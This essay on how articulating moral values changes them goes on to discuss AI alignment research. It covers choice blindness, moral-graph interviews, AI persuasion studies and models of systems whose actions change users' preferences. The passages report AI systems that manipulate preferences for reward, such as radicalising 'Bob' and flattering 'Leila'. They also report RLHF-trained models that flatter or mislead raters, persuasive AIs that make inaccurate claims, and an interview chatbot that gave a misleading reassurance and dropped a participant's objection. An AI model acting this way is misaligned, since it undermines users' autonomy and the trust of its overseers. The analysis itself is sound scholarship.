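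The dilemma shows that Murdoch's view isn't more historical than Congdon's, but it doesn't help Congdon with the servants, and the thinner claim may make things worse. If people themselves articulate the kind to which they belong, a racist can articulate it too, and the grammatical claim can't show that he is wrong. Congdon would have to criticise him in other ways, for example by pointing out what he has to ignore about the people he leaves out. But Hopwood's alternative doesn't help much more in practice. If nobody can define the Good, people still have to look at the servants' lives and say what is missing from them, such as the ability to wonder whether they should be serving at all.

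### What Taylor means by moral sources

Taylor also thinks that people's values depend on something beyond those values. In *Sources of the Self*, he distinguishes the ordinary goods of a life, such as courage or family affection, from what makes them good, which he calls *constitutive goods*. He also calls these *moral sources*, because he thinks people draw strength from loving or revering them. His main examples are God, nature and human reason. Two doctors working unpaid in the same refugee camp might agree about how to treat the patients but have different moral sources. One might see every patient as a child of God, while the other reveres the dignity of rational beings.

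Burleigh (2025) says in *Ethics in a Realistic Spirit* that Taylor writes long histories of moral ideas partly to reconnect readers with sources that modern life may obscure. But Taylor doesn't have to think that the sources themselves change. A believer, for example, can hold that God never changes but people's understanding of him does. Arto Laitinen remarks in the chapter *The engaged view and the reality of value* that Taylor seems to be both a historicist and a universalist. So Taylor can agree with Congdon that articulations change people without agreeing that morality has no fixed part.

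In *Strong Evaluation Without Sources*, Laitinen (2008) defends qualified versions of two of Taylor's claims, that human beings can't avoid strong evaluation and that some values are real, though cultures express them differently. He rejects the further claim that these values must ultimately depend on a moral source, and thinks Taylor would do better without it. In another chapter, *Personhood as strongly valued* (2008), he argues that people deserve respect directly because they are beings who judge their own desires and lives by standards of worth.

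This seems right about why patients matter. If someone asks the doctors why they should treat a man with cholera, "He's a person, and he's dying" is a good enough answer. Thinking of God may get the religious doctor through a fourth night without sleep, and Taylor is right to take that seriously. But what keeps her going may be different from what makes the man worth saving, and the other doctor can save him too.

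However, dropping moral sources doesn't get rid of everything fixed. Cohen would ask Laitinen why the fact that someone is a person supports the conclusion that we should respect him. Bertram suggests that the most basic principles may have the form "all beings with characteristics X have the right to equal concern and respect". If X is being a strong evaluator, the principle would hold for any such being at any time. Laitinen could answer that being a person supports respect directly, without a further principle. He would then, like Congdon, be rejecting Cohen's second premise, but without appealing to life-forms.

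### Sharon Street's constructivism

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks we don't need any fixed values. Her theory is a kind of constructivism, but it relies much less on idealised agents than the theories of Rawls and Korsgaard. In her view, what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values once they have the facts right. Street doesn't think any particular values follow from being someone who values things, so people who start with different values may end up with different reasons.

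Sharon Street gives an influential argument against realism in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. Suppose there are moral truths that are independent of everyone's values. If natural selection had nothing to do with these truths, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist might say instead that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. But we don't need moral truths to explain why caring parents left more descendants. Street concludes that values depend on the creatures who hold them.

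Her view allows articulations to change what they are about, because a person who comes to see her life differently may come to value different things. But if Ruth decides that she has reason to ruin Paul, her decision doesn't make this true. She is wrong if it conflicts with the rest of what she values, or if it depends on a false belief about how he got the job. So a judgment can be mistaken even if there is no unchanging standard behind it, which is a serious challenge to the immutability thesis.

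Constructivists can also answer Cohen's "Facts and Principles". *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism* argues that Cohen is discussing how principles depend on each other logically, while constructivists ask how we can justify them. If we don't assume that there are objective moral facts, we may have to justify even our most basic principles partly by facts about human beings. On this view, Cohen would have to argue for objective moral facts before he could refute constructivism.

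The drawback of Street's view is that somebody could have terrible values without making any mistake. She accepts that if Caligula valued torturing people above everything else, and all his values and beliefs fitted together, he would have reason to torture them. She adds that he would be very unlike any real human being, and that we may not be imagining him properly. We could still hate him and do everything we could to stop him, but we couldn't truthfully tell him that he had a reason to stop. Foot would say that he was a defective human being, however well his values fitted together. Her view probably wouldn't persuade him to stop either, but it is closer to what most people think about torturers.

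### Which moral claims words can shape

In her review *Moral Articulation*, Mason accepts that people's understanding of humiliation may affect what is wrong with it, but she finds it very hard to see how the same could be true of murder or of causing someone physical pain. Congdon's distinction between describing and articulating supports her about pain. The ability to feel a burn is biological, and he says that people usually describe such features of their life-form rather than articulate them. The wrong of causing pain does depend on what creatures are like, since evolution could have produced creatures who felt no pain and so couldn't be wronged in this way. But this doesn't show that the wrong depends on the creatures' words.

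Murder is a little more complicated. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined beings who could hardly injure each other, and Rossi notes that they would have quite different obligations from ours. People can't become like that by finding new words, but they can change which killings they call murder. A country may at first treat killing a man in a duel as an affair of honour and later as murder. This can change how people feel about duels and how many young men die in them, but it doesn't change what a man loses when another man shoots him.

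Mason suggests that morality may have both fixed and changing parts, and that neither need be more basic. This fits the examples better than thorough historicism does. It also differs from Kant's view, because what friends owe each other needn't follow from a fixed principle and facts about friendship. Cohen would keep asking why friends owe each other these things, and he might well find a principle that doesn't change, such as "Be loyal to your friends." But two friends trying to work out what loyalty means for them may learn very little from it.

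We can often tell how likely words are to shape a moral claim by asking whether someone could suffer the wrong where nobody had the concept of it. A baby can burn her hand on a stove before she knows what a stove is, and a prisoner can starve whatever language people speak. So words are least likely to shape the claims that it is wrong to burn babies for fun or to starve prisoners. They are most likely to shape claims about what counts as an insult, what friends can expect of each other, or whether somebody has wasted her life. These depend on how people understand themselves and one another, and new words can change that understanding. The general claims that we should keep promises and not humiliate people fall in between. Words can change what counts as a promise or a humiliation, but it is much harder to believe that they could make it all right to humiliate someone for fun.

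This test is about what people understand, not what the victim feels. Suppose two nurses mock a woman with advanced dementia, who doesn't notice. They still wrong her, and Congdon can agree, because he accepts that people can suffer injustice without feeling anything. But the wrong depends on what mockery means to the people around her, so it is still the kind of wrong that words might shape.

A single act can also include wrongs of both kinds. When Carmita Wood's boss groped her, he used her body against her will, which would have been wrong whatever anyone called it. The further wrong that Farley's definition describes depends much more on how people see women at work.

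## What happens when people are asked to state their values

If new words can change what people find insulting, asking people about insults may change their views as well as record them. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists misled people about answers they had just given.

### Defending the opposite view

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people walking through a park in Sweden and gave them a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half got general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The rest got topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

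A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed new versions of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now found the same mark beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked everyone to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what the person had intended.

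People noticed a little under half of the reversals, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% missed at least one of the two reversals in their own answers. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Three raters judged transcripts of what people had said, without knowing their original answers. Counting only cases where all three raters agreed, 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

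Indifference doesn't explain why people missed the reversals. The missed reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme answers went unnoticed. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice. Some participants may have noticed and kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, but the experimenters made it easy to correct an answer and asked increasingly pointed questions afterwards. The people who did notice usually assumed they had misread the statement.

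Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that most moral attitudes aren't real, or that most surveys are meaningless. A less drastic possibility is that many participants saw merit in both sides. Someone who wants to forbid email surveillance may also be afraid of terrorism, and if she thinks she voted to permit surveillance, she can defend that vote with a real worry. Her defense is then a false explanation of the mark she made, but it may still be a sincere statement of something she cares about.

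### Whether the change lasts

The people in the park learned about the trick straight afterwards, so nobody could tell whether their new views would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, with 140 people at a Swedish university, and then repeated the experiment with 232 more. Participants used a tablet to mark, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as the state taking over schools from local authorities. The experimenter then went through four answers with each participant, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. All participants had to read out their position, and half also had to give reasons for it. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

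Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated those proposals again a few minutes later, 73% of their new ratings in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the opposite side from their original answers. After a week, the figures were 41% and 47%. Some of this was ordinary fluctuation, since people had also changed sides on 12% to 17% of the unaltered proposals by then.

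Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Combined estimates from both experiments imply that people who accepted an altered answer and only read it out moved about 20 points towards it, while those who also defended it moved about 30. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points.

But these figures may exaggerate the effect of the trick. Although the software chose at random which answers to alter, the figures cover only the alterations that participants accepted, and they accepted more when they had been unsure to begin with. People who had to give reasons also corrected more of the altered answers (about 55%, against 45% in the other group), so those who still accepted one may have been unusually easy to move. If we count every altered answer, including those participants corrected, asking for reasons made no clear difference. The alterations still had a real but much smaller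 effect, moving ratings by about 5 points after a week in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

The effect also varies from place to place. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick during a Swedish general election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the altered replies. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback on a survey made people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants there were also less confident of the reversed answers than of their own, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal, perhaps because they still had some sense of their original view.

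### False beliefs about one's own answers

Suppose a man marks his support for state control of schools at 20. The tablet shows him 75 as his answer, and he explains why he is in favour. A week later he marks 60. His belief that he supports the proposal has become true, partly because he accepted that belief, as we would expect from Taylor's account.

But the belief was false when he formed it, which we know because the tablet stored his first answer. Ruth has no such record of what she felt before dinner. The experiments work only because people are wrong about the answers they gave, so they don't show that people can't be wrong about their own views.

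The experiments also don't show who should run the schools. The reasons the man finds at the tablet may be better than his original ones. If so, his opinion about education may have improved, even though he has a false belief about his past.

His case also differs from articulation, which starts with an unclear feeling, because he had made a definite mark on a scale and the tablet showed him a false record of it. But the experiments confirm that accepting a statement of one's own view, and even defending it fluently, is weak evidence that the statement was accurate at the start.

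### Building a moral graph

This is a problem for anyone who wants to build an AI system around people's values, because the easiest way to check a statement of someone's values is to ask them whether it is right. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman rely heavily on this check in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Following Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, except those that are merely practical. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, wanting a place where you can talk intimately is a value, but needing one that is open is merely practical.

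They also think that single words like "honesty" are too vague to guide a machine. One person who values honesty may attend to how strong her evidence is, and another to how someone might misread her. So they ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. Their procedure has four steps:

1. *Interview.* Each participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks the participant what an AI should consider in its reply. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it may ask what good the rule protects, when she has lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so.
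2. *Card.* The model turns the interview into a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes.
3. *Comparison.* GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from the value on one card to the value on another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
4. *Aggregation.* If most of the people who judge a move think it made the person wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second and label it with the context. The cards and arrows make up the *moral graph*. An algorithm called PageRank, designed for ranking web pages, then ranks the cards.

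Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. This may be because it clarifies what mattered about the other value, or because it balances that value against something else that matters. For example, participants thought someone who wanted to motivate a child became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, apparently because curiosity is a better route to the sense of achievement that discipline was meant to give. They didn't rank igniting curiosity above or below fostering a healthy family environment.

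PageRank gives a card credit for being judged wiser than cards that rank highly. Suppose some people judge card B wiser than card A, and others judge C wiser than B. C then benefits from the support for B, although nobody compared C with A. A simple vote would not count that support toward C.

The third step resembles Taylor's test, which compares a move from one view to another with the move back. But GPT-4 wrote the stories for this step to make each move look like a plausible gain. A stricter test would tell some participants the reverse story, in which a father learns that curiosity fades and that discipline gets a child through school. If they too thought he had become wiser, the arrow from discipline to curiosity would be much weaker evidence of a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that they don't know how far a convincing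 story can sway people.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

Five hundred Americans, a sample representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, tried the procedure. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgments formed only one small loop.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The researchers also ran two exercises with 300 Americans each on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The moral graph got higher ratings than the Pol.is exercises on all the questions they compared.

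Participants also saw their card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their card's position was fair. An appendix describes what appears to be the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser card over their own. The second description would be a much stronger finding, since people can think a ranking is fair without changing their minds.

One result suggests that the graph can detect relevant experience. In 60 interviews about the abortion question, participants said that they had had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, although it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. But it came from only 22% of the 60 interviews, or about 13 people, and the paper tracks only this card.

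Klingefjord and colleagues also asked participants which cards would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Participants selected cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this to show that the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them, but it could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that people would accept them almost anywhere.

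This early trial used three questions in one country and produced a graph rather than a working system. The team said it was training a model on a larger graph, but didn't yet know whether users would prefer the result.

### Whether the interviewer shapes the card

The paper prints one interview in full. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. Later she said she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was in college and mostly concerned about herself. She remembered being scared, and said she now thinks about how others would feel. The chatbot summed up almost every answer before asking another question. At one point it suggested she valued "the process of maturation and reflection".

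Her card was called "Religious Adherence". It mentions feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she hadn't brought up, and leaves out her fear and her concern for other people's feelings. She accepted the card but said it should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. When she still said no, it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot then ended the interview, but the printed card doesn't include this limit. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the graph is meant to shape how a model responds to people in general.

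The chatbot had much the same role as Ruth's friend, who suggested a word and waited to see whether Ruth would accept it. But a friend influences only a few people. If a chatbot tends to interpret what people tell it in terms of "growth" and "reflection", this tendency could affect hundreds of interviews, and the graph would make it look as if hundreds of people had independently agreed.

If a participant's new card seemed to mean the same as one already in the collection, the system showed them the older card instead, so some participants saw a card that wasn't based on their own interview. When the researchers checked these matches with participants, 95% felt that the card represented them well. This is somewhat reassuring, but many people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted the opposite of what they had said, so we can't assume that participants would notice when a similar card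 left out something they cared about.

Klingefjord and colleagues didn't vary the interviewer's wording, so we can't tell from their study how much it affected the cards. To test this, researchers could first ask each participant to write, in her own words, about a difficult choice she had made and what mattered to her in it. They would then randomly assign her either an interviewer that only asks questions or one that sums up each answer in the language of growth and reflection. If the second interviewer produced many more cards about growth, its wording would be shaping them. Judges who didn't know which interviewer each participant had been given could then compare the cards with what participants had written beforehand, to see which interviewer distorted their values more. The second might distort them less, because someone who starts with a slogan may need help to get past it.

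The tone of a description may matter too. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people received flattering feedback implying that they were open-minded. The paper suggests that the results might have been different if the feedback had called them "wishy-washy".

### Principles from people's written reasons

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) avoid an interviewer's influence by using things that people have already written. They want to produce a *constitution*, which here means a list of principles in ordinary language that developers use to train a model. An earlier method infers these principles from records of which of two answers people preferred, but people can prefer the same answer for very different reasons.

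In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two possible answers both politely ask what this means. An annotator prefers the longer one because she or he finds the shorter one a little snarky for asking the user to rephrase the question in English. From the choice alone, we might wrongly guess that the annotator wanted more detail.

Their method therefore starts from the reasons people gave for such preferences, together with general statements people had written about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites these as principles, software groups similar principles together, and the model summarises each group. The summaries are then scored to select which to keep. In a survey, participants preferred the resulting constitution to one from the earlier method, both for themselves and for widespread use. They also considered it more coherent, more pluralistic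 and better grounded morally. Models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well on standard tests, but the one trained on the new constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. These results don't show whether written reasons work better than interviews, since the comparison was with another automatic method.

The rewriting can also change what people said. One person wrote, "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses", and the model turned this into the principle that AI should not provide such responses. The writer may have wanted a rule for everybody, or may have been talking only about their own conversations. The researchers worked from existing data, so the writer couldn't object, unlike the participant who wanted her card to apply only to Christians.

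People seem to state different values depending on what prompts them. Bell and colleagues found that people explaining why they preferred one answer mostly mentioned directness and helpfulness, while people describing in advance how AI should behave mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often. The two sets of statements came from separate datasets, so the contributors may have cared about different things. But the same person could plausibly give both kinds of answer, because someone comparing two harmless replies has little reason to mention safety.

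Another weakness of written reasons is that people may come up with them afterward. In the survey in the park, people gave fluent reasons for answers they had never given, so the annotator may have thought of the complaint about snarkiness only after choosing. The complaint would still be useful as a standard the annotator is willing to defend, even if it didn't cause the preference.

### Persuading people and helping them speak

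An AI used to persuade people can also change their stated views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

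Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners 4.7 points more than the comparison chat did, and professional canvassers moved theirs 6.9 points more. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win large bonuses, reached 8.3 points, and the AI systems exceeded that by 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

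The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims more often.

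Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered about the policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so people who would normally avoid such conversations might respond differently.

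The researchers gave the AI a position before these conversations began, and it argued for the same policy whether its partner had a settled objection, a vague worry or no opinion. But when someone tries to help another person articulate a view, the outcome should depend on what that person already partly believes.

Suppose a hospital plans to let relatives watch patients through cameras, and a nurse feels uneasy about it without knowing why. A persuader might send her dozens of facts about falls and safety until she supports the plan. If a friend instead asks what bothers her, she might remember a patient who hid his face whenever visitors came in, and decide that the trouble with the cameras is that sick people couldn't choose when to be seen. Either conversation would change what she says in a survey, and she may learn something true from either, but only in the second does her answer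 come from something she already felt.

The two are harder to tell apart when the friend suggests the words. If he says "It's about dignity, isn't it?", he may have found what she was looking for or given her a respectable reason that has little to do with the patient. She can't tell which he has done just from feeling understood. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how well their partner had understood them, and the unrestricted AI scored about 7 points higher than the AI that wrote short, slow messages, although both were trying to change people's minds.

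A better sign is how the other person responds when she objects. A persuader tries to overcome her objection, whereas someone helping her articulate a view has to treat it as evidence that the words are wrong. If she tells her friend that dignity isn't quite it, he should drop the word and ask about the patient again. The moral-graph chatbot did worse with the woman who wanted her card to apply only to Christians. It explained why the card was acceptable, narrowed the question, and left her objection out of the card.

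## Whose values a machine should follow

Even if the chatbot had limited the woman's card to Christians, as she asked, designers would still have to decide what a system should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six candidates, some of which seem less reliable if stating a value changes it.

Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant, and after dinner with her friend she types, "Help me get over my envy of Paul."

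The assistant might follow Ruth's *instructions*. Gabriel warns of the danger with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Her instruction has a further problem, because it contains the word "envy". If that word misdescribes what she feels, an assistant that reminds her every morning of Paul's good qualities will help to make it accurate.

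The machine might follow her *intentions* instead. She probably meant that she wants to stop lying awake. Her intentions are a better guide, but people often work out what they intend while saying it, as Congdon's Maurice does when he writes his letter. There may therefore be no finished intention behind her words.

*Revealed preferences*, the ones Ruth's behaviour shows, seem to avoid the trouble because nobody has to ask her anything. What she did before she had a word for her feeling is also some of the best evidence about it. But Gabriel points out that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A system that observed Ruth rereading her appraisals might infer that she enjoys them. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to having little, in which case their choices reflect what they have given up hoping for.

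Ruth's *informed preferences* are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. She would presumably want to know how the manager filled the post. But she can't learn from facts about the firm how much recognition at work should matter to her. Gabriel also notes that a rational, well-informed person can still want to do terrible things.

Naming a feeling makes the least difference to a person's *interests*. Ruth needs sleep and an income whether she is envious or resentful. But Gabriel's list of interests includes a sense of self-worth, which depends more on how Ruth describes herself. Acting in her interest may also be wrong, for example if she would benefit from starting a rumour about Paul.

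Gabriel prefers the last candidate, *values*, under which the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Moral principles can combine the other candidates, for instance by letting people direct a system as they like unless this harms somebody else. He grants that in practice a system can follow only people's beliefs about value. But articulating those beliefs changes them, so his preferred candidate is also one of the most exposed to the problem. Designers still have to specify whose beliefs the system should follow, and from what time.

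### The values people have now

The simplest answer is to follow the values people hold now. The best argument for this is that it leaves them in charge of their own lives. If Ruth says she wants to get over her envy, an assistant that steers her towards a grievance because of its own theory about her is meddling. She can also correct a system that follows what she says much more easily than one that follows what she would say if she were wiser.

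The main objection is that people's present values may not stay the same long enough for a machine to follow them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how many years a transplant would give them, and how many violent crimes they had committed. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

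Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same choice varied about 6% to 20% of the time on average. They varied more when the choice was hard, with some facts favouring one patient and some the other. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. People who gave the steadiest answers tended to rely on fewer facts over time, which may be because they were getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact.

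This matters for a system that learns from people's choices. When the researchers trained models on each participant's own answers, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The least stable group's errors also usually increased with time since training.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination, or neither. They think it depends on why the person changed, and that choices alone can't show this, so researchers should also collect people's reasons. That seems right, provided researchers check the reasons against the choices. Suppose a woman says in the fourth session that she no longer counts a patient's drinking against him, because illness isn't a punishment. If she has changed her mind, she should have stopped counting it in every case, including those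 she decided slowly.

### When the system changes the person

People in the kidney study changed by themselves. An assistant that talks to someone every day may also change her. A system meant to give people what they want could then succeed either by acting on the preferences they already have or by changing those preferences to fit what it does.

Computer scientists often describe a system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts, the world moves to another state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function,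 and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now score each showing at −100, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would score it at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time and plans at least three steps ahead, it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because two later gains outweigh the first loss. If the system always uses his original scores, it will leave him alone. But if Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, a system using his original scores will keep him believing them, and will restore his belief if he starts to have doubts.

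In another invented case, the scores depend on who does the scoring. Leila is learning the cello and wants to play Bach well. Her practice app can give her the hard exercises she asked for, which will leave her values unchanged. Or it can give her easy tunes and a lot of praise, and after two weeks she will want only easy tunes. With her current values, Leila would give the exercises 6 points a week and the tunes 2. After the change, she would give the exercises 3 and the tunes 9. The table shows the totals for ten weeks.

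| Who does the scoring | Leave her values alone | Shift her values |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Leila | 60 | 20 |
| Later Leila | 30 | 90 |
| Whoever she is each week | 60 | 76 |
| Whoever she is at the end | 60 | 90 |
| Earlier and later Leila added together | 90 | 110 |

Of Leila's two selves, only the earlier one favours leaving her alone. Adding their points assumes that a point means the same to both. If later Leila's points were worth half as much, leaving her alone would win by 75 to 65. Nobody knows how to measure what a point is worth to each of them.

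The result also depends on how far ahead the app plans. If it scores each week by the values she holds that week, the shift scores lower over four weeks (22 against 24) but higher over five (31 against 30). Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if changing someone permanently leads to a higher average score than any policy that leaves her as she is, a system that uses her scores at the time will have an incentive to change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead isn't safe either, because a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to offer clickbait, even if this eventually makes people distrust everything it recommends.

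Some current training methods resemble the rows that favour the shift. Carroll and colleagues compare the third row to recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time. They compare the fourth to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. Because people rate an answer after reading it, the model can earn higher ratings by flattering or misleading them.

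A system that follows a person's earlier values may still interfere with her life. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a weakness in each. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as having no help from the system. If the baseline is leaving Leila alone, this rule forbids the shift, because earlier Leila would lose 40 points. But the rule will often prevent the system from doing anything at all.

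The same numbers could describe a gambler whose assistant gradually interests him in evening walks, an idea he would have hated earlier but is later glad of. Most people would approve of this and disapprove of what the app did to Leila, though the table is identical. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

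The table doesn't show whether the new values are faithful to anything. Perhaps Leila never much liked Bach and got the ambition from a strict teacher, in which case the easy tunes may have helped her find out what she enjoys. Or perhaps the praise just wore her down. The model can represent a change from one θ to another, but nothing in it makes the later θ a better or worse account of the earlier one. Carroll and colleagues suggest partly fixing this by letting people's reward functions score changes in themselves as well as events in the world. Leila could then say that she doesn't mind losing interest in Bach, but does mind losing it because an app flattered her.

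### An assistant that remembers who you were

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) later extended this from one person to a whole population. They imagine that everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls her towards that estimate. Because the estimate averages over the past, the assistant pulls her towards the values she used to hold. Meanwhile her circumstances change, and so do the values that would suit them best.

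In the simplest version there is one user, and the best-suited values move at a steady speed *v*. She ends up trailing behind them by a distance of

(α + λ)*v* / (λ*w*),

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its estimate, and *w* is how quickly she learns from experience. With the default settings in their simulations (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), she trails by 40*v*. With no influence from the assistant, she would trail by 20*v*. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the distance would fall from 40*v* to 24*v*.

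The gap between the user and the assistant's estimate of her is *v*/λ, which doesn't depend on α. So a more influential assistant leaves her further behind changes in her circumstances but seems to understand her just as well. In the simulations, people whose assistants influenced them strongly adapted poorly to an extreme change in circumstances, and they kept using the assistants heavily throughout.

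The same thing could happen to Ruth. In March she tells her assistant that she is envious, and it makes a note. By June she has begun to wonder about the unadvertised post, but the assistant is still suggesting ways to be more generous to Paul. These suggestions fit what she told it, so she has little reason to think anything is wrong.

In the model, one set of values suits a society's circumstances best, and people are scored by how close their own values come to it. In the imagined fishing town, the women who gave way to their husbands would count as well adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claims, and that resisting a social change can be morally necessary. Their result is therefore about how fast people change, and an assistant can slow a change for the worse as well as one for the better.

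Designers might judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express. Leila's app would easily pass this test. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* concludes more generally that designers can't use this test to distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that satisfies their preferences by shaping them.

### What people would want after reflection

Earlier Leila and later Leila might both be wrong. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a very powerful system should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, the system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those idealised wishes agree.

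The best argument for this approach is that people already want others to treat them this way. If a man reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, his friend should knock it out of his hand. The approach would also let a system correct mistakes that a whole society shares. A system that followed the dominant values of a slave-owning society would have helped its slaveholders, but we can hope that they would have wanted something else with enough knowledge and reflection.

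Carroll and colleagues count this as one of their eight rules, the one that privileges a single reward function. They object that somebody has to decide which reward function to privilege. If articulations can be self-confirming, the problem is harder, because reflection may not lead to a single result even when everyone agrees how to reflect.

Suppose a system simulates Ruth thinking about the promotion a hundred times, varying only which word occurs to her first. Perhaps 50 of the simulated Ruths decide that they are envious and 50 that they are resentful, and each endorses her conclusion after living with it for a year. The system then has no single idealised Ruth to follow, because the simulations have produced two who disagree about what she feels.

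A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that these Ruths don't know enough. If the system tells all of them how the manager chose Paul, and reminds them what they did before they had a word for the feeling, many will change their minds. This is a good reply, and the added information would probably resolve most of the disagreement about whether the resentment is warranted. It is less likely to resolve how much recognition at work should matter to Ruth. One Ruth may end up ambitious and another content with a quiet life, though neither is missing any facts.

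The proposal allows for this, since the system would act only where the idealised wishes agree. All the Ruths want to sleep, and none wants Paul to lose his job. But that gives the system little basis for acting in the rest of her life. That may be the right result, because a system that can't tell what she would come to want has a good reason to let her decide.

Some reflection is also worth doing oneself. If a system predicted what two friends would conclude about their friendship after a long, honest talk and sent them that conclusion, they would miss the talk itself.

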